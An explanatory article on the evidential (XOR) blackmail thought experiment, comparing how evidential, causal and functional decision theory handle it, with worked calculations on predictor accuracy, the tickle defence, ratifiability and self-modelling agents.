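# Evidential blackmail: a decision problem in which evidential decision theory pays for good news

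## The case and the reasoning that leads to payment

Evidential blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A wealthy agent fears a piece of bad news. A researcher who knows whether the news is true, and can foresee what the agent will do, asks the agent for a large sum. The researcher makes this request only if the news is false and the agent will pay, or the news is true and the agent will refuse. Paying does not affect whether the news is true, since that is already settled. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, used the case against evidential decision theory (EDT), one of the two standard theories of rational choice, because an agent that follows EDT pays.

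### Acts as causes and acts as signs

EDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on your doing it. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), is the rule to choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. The two rarely disagree in everyday life. Studying for an exam makes you more likely to pass, and learning that you will study is also evidence that you will pass, so both rules favour studying. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simple example of evidence without causal influence. If a coin's bias is unknown, a first toss that lands heads is evidence that the next will too, but does not affect it.

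Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put the two theories into formulas that differ in a single term. Let K range over the ways things might stand with everything that the act cannot influence, and let u(K, A) be the value the agent expects from doing A if K holds, with the effects of A included. Slightly condensed, the formulas are:

EDT: V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) × u(K, A)

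CDT: U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) × u(K, A)

An EDT agent weights each K by its probability given the act, so it treats its own act as evidence about things the act cannot affect. A CDT agent uses the unconditional probability of each K instead.

Evidential blackmail turns on a message, so the formulas also need a place for what the agent has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, supply one. For an agent that has observed x, they define the choice as follows, where E is the expected value of the outcome V:

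EDT: the act a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT: the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act to a directly, recalculating whatever is causally downstream of it, and leaving everything else unchanged. The EDT formula compares only acts to which the agent gives nonzero probability, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined.

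The standard case in which the two rules disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Conditional on taking one box, the agent can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on taking both, it can expect only $11,000, so an agent that follows EDT takes one. An agent that follows CDT reasons that the money is already either in the box or not. Whatever probability it gives to the box being full, that probability is the same for both acts, so it takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000.

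David Lewis, who defended taking both boxes, criticized evidential, or noncausal, decision theory for "an irrational policy of managing the news" (*Causal decision theory*, 1988, reprinted from 1981). Managing the news means choosing an act because it is a sign of good facts that it does not cause.

But Newcomb's problem is a weak basis for that accusation. Isaacs and Levinstein, who think Lewis was right about EDT, point out that philosophers still dispute which choice is correct, and that other theories, such as functional decision theory, also recommend taking only one box, for reasons unrelated to good news. A critic of EDT would do better with a case in which EDT's recommendation is plainly bad and rival theories don't share it.

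### From the smoking lesion to the trading agent

For a long time the usual candidate was the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1 million. An agent that follows EDT in the straightforward way gives up the $1,000 because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the cancer.

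The recommendation not to smoke, which seems plainly bad, supports the critic only if the agent doesn't know its own desires. Fallenstein (2014) explained why this matters for an artificial agent in *Exploiting EDT*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 10 November 2014. An AI system would know its own utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, so it would know whether it valued smoking, or whatever goal took the place of smoking. The lesion influences the act only through that desire. Once the system has taken the desire into account, lighting a cigarette gives it no further evidence about the lesion. The probability of cancer is then the same for both acts, and an agent that follows EDT smokes. Fallenstein called this an AI-centred version of the tickle defence, the argument that an agent who knows its own motives gets no further evidence from its act.

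A better case would have to keep the act informative even for an agent with full access to its own desires. Newcomb's problem does this because the evidence comes from a prediction of the act itself. Fallenstein reported having devised, with Nate Soares, a case that uses the same mechanism and makes the resulting choice much harder to defend. Both were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI. Their case was a variation on an earlier thought experiment of Fallenstein's, in which a person wakes in the year 2100 and receives a button that would kill the person and some friends in a terrible way. The person learns that either humanity has flourished and a predictor foresaw that the person would press the button, or humanity has died out and the predictor foresaw that the person would not. Evidential reasoning favours pressing the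 button, as if that could save the world. The new version replaced the fate of humanity with money.

Fallenstein first described the trick as a way to "money-pump" EDT agents, a term that usually means draining someone's money by leading them repeatedly through a loop of inconsistent preferences. Daniel Dewey suggested in a comment on the post that the weakness was more specific, in that EDT agents want to manage the news and someone else can charge them heavily for doing so. Fallenstein changed the wording accordingly.

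The case reached a wider readership five weeks later, as the "Evidential Blackmail problem" in MIRI's technical report 2014-7. MIRI's *New report* (2014), dated 16 December, announced the report. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), an extended version of a conference paper, followed in July 2015, so some later authors date the case to 2015. Many of them also call it XOR blackmail, the name of a later restatement.

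### When the message arrives

An artificial agent trades on the stock market and has grown rich. It has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that will force the executive to resign, and it expects to lose $150 million if there is one.

An AI researcher has the agent's source code and has learned, from information the agent lacks, whether there is a scandal. The researcher is honest, and the agent knows it. In the forum post, the researcher was only very good at predicting how AI systems behave in simple thought experiments. Soares and Fallenstein simplified the arithmetic by making the predictions perfect for any agent whose code the researcher has.

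The researcher then predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a message written in advance. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Otherwise the agent hears nothing. In the message, the researcher explains this procedure in full, assures the agent that one of the two conditions for sending holds without indicating which, and finally requests the $100 million.

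The outcome depends only on whether there is a scandal and whether the agent is disposed to pay on receiving the message, which gives four possible cases.

| Disposition on receiving the message | Scandal? | Chance, given the disposition | Does the message arrive? | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No | 99.6% | Yes | $100 million |
| Pay | Yes | 0.4% | No | $150 million |
| Refuse | No | 99.6% | No | Nothing |
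| Refuse | Yes | 0.4% | Yes | $150 million |

"Blackmail" is a slightly misleading name, because the researcher makes no threat and has no power over the scandal. The payment does not buy protection either. An agent disposed to pay still loses $150 million whenever there is a scandal, but gets no message beforehand. Nor does the payment buy useful information. Fallenstein noted that the researcher could have sold the agent the truth about the executive, but not for much, since a scandal was so unlikely. Even if early knowledge let the agent escape the entire loss, it would be worth at most 0.4% of $150 million, or $600,000. The researcher's scheme brings in more than 160 times as much.

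### The calculation with the message in hand

Suppose the message has come. An agent that follows EDT now asks what it should expect conditional on the message and on each of its two possible acts. Only two rows of the table are compatible with a message. If the agent pays, it is in the row with no scandal. If it refuses, it is in the row with one. The probability of a scandal is therefore 0 given the message and payment, and 1 given the message and refusal. In millions of dollars:

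Expected loss given the message and payment = 0 × (150 + 100) + 1 × 100 = 100

Expected loss given the message and refusal = 1 × 150 + 0 × 0 = 150

The agent pays because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The initial 0.4% probability of a scandal doesn't affect the calculation because, with a perfect predictor, the message and the act together fix whether there is a scandal.

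The arithmetic is correct, but Soares and Fallenstein objected to how the agent uses it, since its choice has no effect on whether the scandal has occurred. When the agent pays, there is no scandal, and there would have been none had it kept its money. They argued that conditioning on an act brings in correlations with whatever might lead the agent to perform it, and that these correlations should not count in judging what the act would achieve. In their second, odder example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had struck its hardware. Conditional on taking the best option, the agent has a damaged machine and would pay a good deal to have someone reset it. Evidential reasoning can then count the damage against the best option, even though taking that option does not cause the damage.

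### The calculation before any message

Now go back to a time before the researcher has sent anything, and compare an agent disposed to pay with an agent disposed to refuse. Each faces the same 0.4% chance of a scandal. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are:

Disposed to pay: 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = 0.6 + 99.6 = 100.2

Disposed to refuse: 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 0 = 0.6

The agent that would refuse to pay is better off by $99.6 million on average, which is the $100 million payment multiplied by the 99.6% chance of having to make it.

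So refusal looks worse by $50 million after the message arrives, but better by almost $100 million before it does. The two results are consistent because the first compares only agents who get the message, while the second compares all agents. If there are a thousand agents disposed to pay and a thousand disposed to refuse, each with its own rumour and its own researcher, then on average four agents in each group suffer a scandal. Among those disposed to pay, the 996 without a scandal get the message and pay $100 million each, while the four with a scandal get no message. Among those disposed to refuse, the four with a scandal get the message, while the other 996 get no message and keep all their money.

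The calculation made on receipt covers only the agents who hold a message: 996 payers who have each lost $100 million and four refusers who have each lost $150 million. The payers in this group have done better, but the researcher selected the group by sending the message only to payers without a scandal and refusers with one. Across all two thousand agents, disposition and scandal are unrelated. An agent's disposition determines how often it receives the message, which is nearly always if it would pay and once in 250 cases if it would refuse. Statisticians meet the same pattern when they study only cases selected by a common effect of two variables, and find a correlation between them that is absent in the whole population.

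An EDT agent can foresee all this. Abram Demski, another commenter on Fallenstein's post, observed that if such an agent learned of the scheme early enough, it would send the researcher's emails straight to spam and block the researcher's calls. On the figures above, an agent that expected to give in would spend up to $99.6 million on the filter. Demski found this less pathological than paying the researcher, though still an odd way to manage the news, and Fallenstein agreed. The agent's decision rule stays the same throughout, and its choice changes because it learns that the message has arrived. Advocates of updateless choice hold that it should keep to the policy that looked best before the observation, but that is a separate dispute.

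### Refusal under causal decision theory

An agent that follows CDT refuses, and it can reach this decision without considering policies. Soares and Fallenstein drew the problem as a causal graph with four nodes: S for the scandal, R for the researcher's choice whether to send the message, P for the agent's choice whether to pay, and U for the agent's utility in dollars. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts P off from its causes, sets it to "pay" or "refuse", and follows the consequences through the graph. Changing P does not affect S. Let q be the probability the agent gives to a scandal after reading the message. Its expected loss, in millions of dollars, is then 150q + 100 if it pays and 150q if it refuses, so refusing is better by $100 million for any value of q.

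The message can still be terrible news for this agent. If it knows it is the kind of agent that refuses, it can infer from the message that there is a scandal, so q equals 1 and the $150 million is lost. It still refuses, because paying would only increase the loss to $250 million.

Soares and Fallenstein did not conclude that everyone should adopt CDT. The same paper describes a companion case, counterfactual blackmail, in which the threat is real. A researcher can release a virus that will crash the market and cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying does prevent the crash, so an agent that follows CDT pays. The researcher releases the virus because the agent would pay, and would not have released it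 if the agent were sure to refuse.

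## XOR blackmail and the size of the stakes

### The termite letter

In 2017 the case moved from the stock market to an ordinary house. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether the rumour is true. A greedy predictor, accurate and known for honesty, has found out, and drafts a letter. In it she tells the homeowner that she has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of two statements is true:

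(i) the rumour is false, and you will pay me $1,000 on receiving this letter;

(ii) the rumour is true, and you will not pay me.

The predictor then works out what the homeowner would do on receiving the letter, and sends it only if the condition holds.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which joins two statements into one that is true when exactly one of them is true. The ordinary "or" of logic also allows both. Statements (i) and (ii) can't both be true, because they disagree about the rumour, so the exclusive or is easier to see with the simpler statements "you have termites" and "you will pay". The homeowner gets the letter when exactly one of these is true and hears nothing otherwise.

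Soares and Levinstein credit the case to the 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, and the sending rule is the same. Paying still has no effect on the harm, and EDT still recommends paying for the same reason. But the homeowner would give up only a thousandth of the feared loss, whereas the trading agent had to give up two thirds. Soares and Levinstein expect some readers to be tempted to pay, and hope their analysis will change those readers' minds. They give no prior probability for the termites, while the trading agent assigned the scandal a probability of 0.4%.

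The wording of the message also changed. The original message's two conditions were about what the researcher had predicted, so the message would be true even if the prediction was wrong. The termite letter is about what the homeowner will actually do, so a predictor who makes mistakes will sometimes send a false letter.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a revised version of the paper, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Its abstract omits the word "fatal" from the workshop abstract's claim of "fatal counterexamples" to both EDT and CDT.

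### Setting the output of a procedure

Both versions of the paper propose a third theory. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule to choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Its authors think of a decision procedure as a mathematical function. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other, and an accurate predictor stands to an agent roughly as one calculator stands to the other. For an agent that has observed x, Yudkowsky and Soares define the choice, in slightly simplified notation, as:

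FDT: the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

FDT(x) is the output of the agent's procedure when its input is x. The CDT formula sets the physical act and conditions on the observation. The FDT formula sets the procedure's output, along with everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. It uses the observation only to select which output to set, such as the response to a letter or to no letter, and doesn't condition on it.

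A homeowner who follows FDT asks what would happen if her procedure responded to such letters by paying or by refusing, rather than how likely termites are now that a letter has come. Soares made this comparison in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. If the procedure pays, she gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 when there are termites, and gets a letter and loses $1,000 when there are none. If it refuses, she gets a letter and loses $1,000,000 when there are termites, and gets no letter and loses nothing when there are none. The chance of termites is the same either way. Refusing is as good as paying if the house is infested and $1,000 better if it isn't.

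Soares and Levinstein put the argument a little differently. Their homeowner reckons that paying would cost $1,001,000 with termites and $1,000 without, while refusing would cost $1,000,000 with termites and nothing without. Refusing therefore dominates, meaning that it is better whether or not the house has termites. But a payer can lose $1,001,000 only if she gets the letter despite having termites, which cannot happen if the predictor is perfect. Soares's version avoids this impossible case and still favours refusal.

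The correspondent suspected that the problem was contradictory. If the predictor is perfect, anyone who receives the letter and pays must have a sound house, so the homeowner seems able to decide, letter in hand, whether she has termites. Soares replied that the homeowner can't decide this and determines only which combinations of letter and termites can occur. If she would refuse to pay, a letter to a sound house is impossible. The predictor still has to imagine her receiving a letter when her house is sound to find out what she would do, and it sends no letter to a sound house because she would refuse in that situation. Levinstein compared this to backward induction in game theory, which involves working out what players would do at stages of a game that rational players never reach.

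CDT also recommends refusing, but it differs from FDT on what would have happened if the homeowner had paid. Suppose she has refused and does have termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of CDT would say that the letter would still have come and she would be another $1,000 poorer. That would require the predictor, who never makes mistakes, to have made one. A follower of FDT would say that the letter would not have come. Both would say that she would still have had termites.

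In Newcomb's problem, FDT agrees with EDT and recommends taking one box. The prediction determines whether the opaque box contains $1 million, so the money depends on the output of the agent's procedure. Setting that output therefore gives the same expected values that EDT gets by conditioning on the act. In the termite case, the prediction affects only whether a letter goes out, not whether there are termites. FDT's calculation includes the link between the agent's choice and the letter but not the link between the choice and the termites, while EDT's includes both.

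This difference matters to FDT's proponents because FDT and EDT agree on most of the problems they use against CDT. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for you there. You can stay in Damascus for free or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. EDT and FDT both recommend staying and saving the dollar. CDT is unstable, since expecting to stay makes fleeing look better and expecting to flee makes staying look better. If we looked only at cases like this, FDT could seem to be EDT in different terms. Because the two theories disagree about the termite letter, Soares and Levinstein can call FDT a genuinely new theory. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the letter supports Lewis's charge against EDT, although they prefer a case of their own that needs no exotic predictor.

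FDT has a gap too, because it requires an agent to ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input, so this means reasoning about something logically impossible. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the workshop paper, compared this to asking how the world would look if a different number were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Soares and Levinstein admitted that FDT needs a full theory of such logical counterfactuals, and of when two procedures are similar enough to count as the same, and that no such theory existed. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on its procedure. A later defence of the theory, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, still concedes that FDT may be under-defined.

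The gap matters little in the termite case, because hardly anyone would say that whether the homeowner has termites depends on her decision procedure. CDT also reaches the same verdict without logical counterfactuals, so the objection to EDT would hold even if FDT were unworkable.

### How good the predictor has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares assumed an infallible predictor for simplicity and said that substituting a fallible one was a trivial exercise. Soares told his correspondent that the problem works with 99% accuracy, and probably even with 51% if termites cost enough more than the payment. The exercise is worth doing because the answer is very different for the two versions. The calculation below uses their sums and also assumes that the predictor is right with the same probability a about agents who would pay and agents who would refuse.

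Let p be the prior probability of the disaster, whether scandal or termites. An agent that would pay can get the message in two ways. Either there is no disaster and the predictor correctly foresees payment, which has probability (1 − p)a, or there is a disaster and the predictor wrongly foresees refusal, which has probability p(1 − a). For an agent that would refuse, the corresponding probabilities are (1 − p)(1 − a) and pa. By Bayes' rule:

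Pr(disaster | message, pay) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Pr(disaster | message, refuse) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

If the disaster costs L and the predictor demands C, an agent that follows EDT pays when:

[Pr(disaster | message, refuse) − Pr(disaster | message, pay)] × L > C

The left-hand side is the most that the agent would pay. With a perfect predictor, it equals L. The table shows how it falls as the predictor gets worse, using the original prior of 0.4% for both versions.

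| Accuracy | Chance of disaster if the agent pays | Chance of disaster if it refuses | Most it would pay, scandal ($150 million) | Most it would pay, termites ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $150 million | $1 million |
| 99.8% | 0.001% | 66.7% | $100.1 million | $667,000 |
| 99% | 0.004% | 28.4% | $42.7 million | $284,000 |
| 90% | 0.04% | 3.5% | $5.2 million | $34,400 |
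| 60% | 0.27% | 0.60% | $498,000 | $3,300 |
| 51% | 0.38% | 0.42% | $48,000 | $320 |

The trading agent pays the $100 million only if the researcher's accuracy is above about 99.8%. At 99% it refuses, because scandals are rarer than the researcher's mistakes. Of 100,000 agents that would refuse, 400 have a scandal, and 396 of those get the message. But 996 of the 99,600 without a scandal also get it, because the researcher wrongly expected them to pay. A refuser who gets the message therefore probably has no scandal.

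The homeowner pays the $1,000 if the predictor's accuracy is above about 53%. That threshold depends on the borrowed prior. If she thinks the chance of termites is at least 1.3%, which is low for a house rumoured to have them, 51% accuracy is enough. So Soares's guess holds for the termite letter at its existing stakes. For the original sums, his 99% would be too low unless the scandal were more likely to begin with. At even odds of a scandal, the trading agent would pay once accuracy passed about 83%.

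The original case doesn't need a near-perfect researcher, since a less accurate one can ask for less. At 99% accuracy, a demand for $42 million would succeed. An agent disposed to pay would receive the message 98.6% of the time, and so would lose about $41 million on average. The assumption of equal error rates matters more. When disasters are rare, mistakes about payers hardly affect the result, which depends mainly on how often the predictor mistakes a refuser for a payer. A predictor who never made that mistake could be wrong about one payer in ten and still collect the full $100 million from those who got the message.

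None of this changes what CDT or FDT recommends. However accurate the predictor is, paying leaves the chance of disaster at p and costs C whenever the message comes.

### A demand without a threat

In ordinary blackmail, refusing to pay causes the harm. Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail, the case of the market-crashing virus, works this way. Yudkowsky and Soares restated it with smaller sums as "mechanical blackmail". The blackmailer has a program that will publish something incriminating about both her and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

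CDT recommends paying, as it does once the virus is out, and EDT agrees. An agent that follows FDT considers what would happen if its procedure refused, and concludes that the blackmailer would never have run the program. The three theories thus give a different pattern of answers in each problem:

| | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual or mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Pay | Pay |
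| CDT | Both boxes | Refuse | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Refuse | Refuse |

FDT refuses to pay in both problems, but its refusal in mechanical blackmail depends on the blackmailer's error rate. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she demands. If her error rate is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and FDT recommends paying. In XOR blackmail, FDT refuses whatever the predictor's error rate, because refusing never causes a loss.

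CDT's recommendation to pay a real blackmailer also has a defence that doesn't apply to the homeowner's payment. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist and critic of FDT, says it is standard lore in his field that being irrational would be better in some situations, and he gives blackmail as an example. On this view, paying can be rational even though the blackmailer would have left a stubborn, irrational victim alone. Paying at least prevents the exposure, whereas the homeowner's $1,000 prevents nothing. If the homeowner is known to refuse, the letter is a free and reliable warning that she needs an exterminator.

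Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected to the name "XOR blackmail" because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. Blackmail in the narrow sense involves a threat to reveal a secret, and extortion more generally involves a threat of harm, but the predictor makes neither threat. Still, the name suits the mistake the case is meant to expose, because a homeowner who pays behaves as she would if the predictor could put termites in the houses of people who refuse.

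## Whether self-knowledge stops the payment

The smoking lesion is not a good objection to EDT if the agent knows what it wants. Soares and Fallenstein meant evidential blackmail to survive that reply. Whether it does depends on how much the agent can know about its own decision and on whether the predictor can ever be wrong.

### The tickle defence, premise by premise

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the defence in the early 1980s. To explain the name, Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone facing Newcomb's problem whose left little finger tickles whenever the opaque box holds the million. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice tells her nothing more about the box. Nobody has such a finger, but Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, a "metatickle", which is a proposition about her own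 beliefs and desires. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If an act is evidence of a fact that it doesn't influence, some common cause lies behind both.
2. The common cause affects a rational agent's act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and she knows this.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Her act therefore tells her nothing about the common cause that she didn't already know.

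In symbols, Pr(S | A, T) = Pr(S | T), where S is the fact, A is the act and T is the metatickle. EDT's conditional probabilities then equal CDT's unconditional ones, so the two theories recommend the same act.

In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion causes cancer and also leads people to smoke by making them love smoking. If an agent notices that she loves smoking and concludes that she has the lesion, she puts her chance of cancer at 99% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 to her and abstaining is worth $10,000, so she smokes. An agent who can't tell what she wants would abstain if smoking raised her estimate of the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

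Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reply and add their own defense of EDT. If everyone followed EDT and abstained, smoking could not correlate with the lesion, so the problem's probabilities would be false. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

But the defence also makes EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who knows the beliefs and desires behind the prediction learns nothing more about it from her choice. An evidentialist who wants the million therefore can't use the defence in that problem.

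### Evidence that comes from the decision

The homeowner with the termite letter knows that she wants to keep her $1,000 and to have a sound house. Her neighbours want the same whether or not they have termites, so her desires don't indicate an infestation. Knowing them therefore can't stop her payment from being evidence about termites, in the way that knowing about a love of smoking stopped smoking from being evidence of the lesion. Soares and Levinstein chose the letter over the smoking lesion partly for this reason, and partly because it doesn't require anyone to be unsure of her own desires.

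Eells's first premise fails here too, because no common cause produces both termites and refusals. In Soares and Levinstein's causal graph, from the journal version of their paper, the homeowner's predisposition affects both her act and the predictor's decision to send the letter, while the infestation separately affects that decision. Termites and refusals are correlated only among people who receive the letter.

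Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the homeowner would pay even with perfect self-knowledge, and even if she knew that she was going to pay. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) draws the same conclusion for an omniscient blackmailer, and extends it to any case where a bad act correlates perfectly with a good outcome.

This seems too quick to me as a reading of "perfect self-knowledge".

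It holds if the phrase covers only beliefs and desires. But the graph also contains the homeowner's predisposition, which she might know. If she did, she could work out from the letter alone whether she had termites, and her act would give her no further evidence. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed EDT, had a version of the defence that suggests including this kind of self-knowledge. As Huttegger explains, Jeffrey took the metatickle to consist of the agent's beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation, when she has almost made up her mind.

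### An agent that is sure it will pay

Abram Demski tried out this kind of self-knowledge in a comment under Fallenstein's original post. Suppose the argument for paying is sound. The trading agent can follow the argument, so it knows that it will pay and that the researcher foresaw this. Because the message came, the agent can infer that there is no scandal. It might as well keep its $100 million, so it refuses, which undermines the argument for paying.

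Jeffrey calls an act ratifiable if it still looks best once you suppose you have decided on it. This notion makes the reasoning easier to check. The agent supposes it has made a decision, works out what the researcher must have foreseen, and compares both acts on that basis.

| Supposed decision | What the message then implies | Loss if the agent pays | Loss if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No scandal | $100 million | Nothing |
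| Refuse | Scandal | $250 million | $150 million |

Refusing is better by $100 million in both rows, so it is the only ratifiable act. An EDT agent that considered only ratifiable acts would therefore refuse.

Two of the four losses are for an agent that decides one thing and does the other, contrary to a prediction that can't be wrong. Those combinations have probability zero, so the conditional values that EDT needs for them are undefined.

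The missing entries have values if the agent can slip, say by failing to carry out its decision one time in a hundred. If the researcher foresees decisions perfectly but not slips, the table is correct as it stands. But if the researcher foresees slips as well, the verdicts reverse. An agent that decided to pay but refused by accident would have received the message because the researcher foresaw the refusal, so there would be a scandal. Given a decision to pay, paying therefore costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, which makes paying ratifiable. Refusing is no longer ratifiable, because if an agent that decided to refuse paid by accident, there would be no scandal. A researcher who predicts acts perfectly, rather than decisions, has to foresee slips, and on that reading Yudkowsky and Soares are right that ratification doesn't help.

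Even when nobody foresees the slips, the agent has to be very sure of its decision. If it is unsure, a refusal looks more like its decision than like a slip, and a decision to refuse would mean a scandal. If agents slip one time in a hundred, the trading agent must be about 98% sure that it has decided to pay before refusing looks better. The homeowner, who has much more at stake relative to the price, must be about 99.999% sure.

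Another problem is how an agent becomes that sure by thinking. Huttegger considers the casual treatment of deliberation the most obvious gap in Eells's and Jeffrey's arguments, and credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with showing that their account of it doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger's own model gets more agreement by dropping one of their assumptions, but the two theories still conflict for agents who expect to carry out their choices imperfectly.

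Complete certainty doesn't help much either. An EDT agent can't evaluate an act it is certain it won't choose, so it refuses if it is certain that it will refuse, but pays if it is certain that it will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow an objection from the philosopher James Joyce that if EDT does well only after someone else has found the best act and convinced the agent that it will choose it, then EDT isn't what identifies the best act.

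### The chicken rule

Demski doubted his own argument. He thought that when the agent imagines refusing, it would probably imagine a world in which the argument for paying fails and the researcher sent the message knowing that the agent would refuse. Refusing would then imply a scandal again. The agent's conclusion therefore depends on how it reasons about actions it can't take.

He then made the question more precise by supposing that the agent has a description of its own source code and follows the "chicken rule": if it can prove which act it will take, it takes a different one, and otherwise it takes the act with the highest conditional expected value. A proof that the agent will pay would make it refuse, so the proof's conclusion would be false. An agent with a sound proof system therefore never finds such a proof, whether of paying or of refusing. Both acts remain possible as far as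 the agent can tell, so EDT can condition on either one.

The same rule removes the premise that the tickle defence needed, because the agent can no longer establish that it is a payer, and so cannot infer that the researcher predicted payment. The agent still knows that the researcher's prediction is correct, whatever it is, so the original calculation still applies and the agent pays.

### Agents that learn their own policy

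Demski later studied agents that estimate their own behaviour instead of trying to prove things about it. They use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Since an agent's output is a mathematical fact about its code, the inductor gradually learns what the agent tends to do.

He compared an evidential and a causal version. Both occasionally explore, taking an act they would not otherwise choose, so that no act's probability falls to zero. The evidential version estimates an act's value from every time it took that act, while the causal version uses only the times it did so while exploring. This is supposed to work like a randomised experiment, removing any correlation between the act and the reasons for it.

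In Demski's version of XOR blackmail, a disaster happens 1% of the time and the researcher asks for half its cost. The causal agent learns to pay because, in the cases where it received a letter, there was a disaster every time it explored by refusing and none when it explored by paying. Paying therefore appears to save half the cost of a disaster. Exploration fails as an experiment because the researcher foresees it and sends letters accordingly. A randomised trial would have a similar flaw if the person choosing which patients to enrol knew how each coin toss would land.

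Surprisingly, the evidential agent learns to take both boxes in a Newcomb's problem where the predictor knows no more about the agent than the agent does, because it knows its own policy and so already knows what the predictor expects. Demski thought that both agents would pay a perfect blackmailer and refuse a fallible one, though he didn't prove it. That fits the calculation with slips, where the answer depended on whether the predictor foresaw them.

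He explained the pattern with what he called the law of logical causality. If learning of an event would change the probability an agent assigns to its own act, the agent must treat the event as an effect of the act. The idea is that an agent that knows its own policy has already accounted for whatever shaped that policy, so anything that would still change that probability must come from something that knows more about the act than the agent does, such as a perfect predictor.

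In Newcomb's problem, the law counts the contents of the box as an effect of the choice, a result that many people like. In the termite letter problem, it makes the termites an effect of the homeowner's refusal, because once she has the letter, she could infer from learning that she has termites that she is going to refuse. Demski described the law as rough, and this strange consequence is a good reason not to accept it as an account of causation.

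In a later comment he noticed that such agents can refuse after all if the disaster is much rarer than their exploration. He assumed a probabilistic chicken rule, which makes an agent do something else when it becomes too sure of its act. Suppose the agent explores 1% of the time and the disaster strikes once in 100,000 rounds. If the agent paid in at least 1% of rounds, nearly every letter would come because it was going to pay. On receiving a letter, it would be about 99.9% sure of paying, which exceeds the rule's 99% limit, so it would refuse. It therefore can't pay that often, and in most rounds the researcher finds that it would refuse and sends nothing.

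The agent keeps its money, but it refuses to pay because it believes that it is about to pay, which Demski called "an absolutely terrible reason." The result also depends on the numbers. With the trading agent's 0.4% chance of a scandal, the same argument would work only if the agent explored at least about 6% of the time. In a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, the mechanism costs the agent the million. The agent sees a full box only when it would take that box alone, so seeing one makes it too sure that it will, and it takes both.

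### Cases with no ratifiable act

Someone could still add ratifiability to EDT as a separate requirement and stipulate that the predictor foresees decisions but not slips. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that the requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict in their counterexample. But they are sceptical of it because in some problems it forbids every act, a standard objection that they trace to the philosopher Andy Egan.

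Death in Damascus is such a problem, and the requirement would make EDT unstable there, as CDT is. Soares and Levinstein value your life at $1,000. If you suppose you have decided to stay, fleeing looks better by $999, and if you suppose you have decided to flee, staying looks better by $1,001.

Defenders can let you randomise, as Joyce's work on unstable decisions suggests. The two acts look equally good when you are 50.05% likely to stay and 49.95% likely to flee, so you could toss a mental coin with that bias. But Death foresees the toss too, so almost half the time you would pay a dollar to flee to Aleppo and die there anyway.

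## Choosing in advance, simulation and the defence of evidential decision theory

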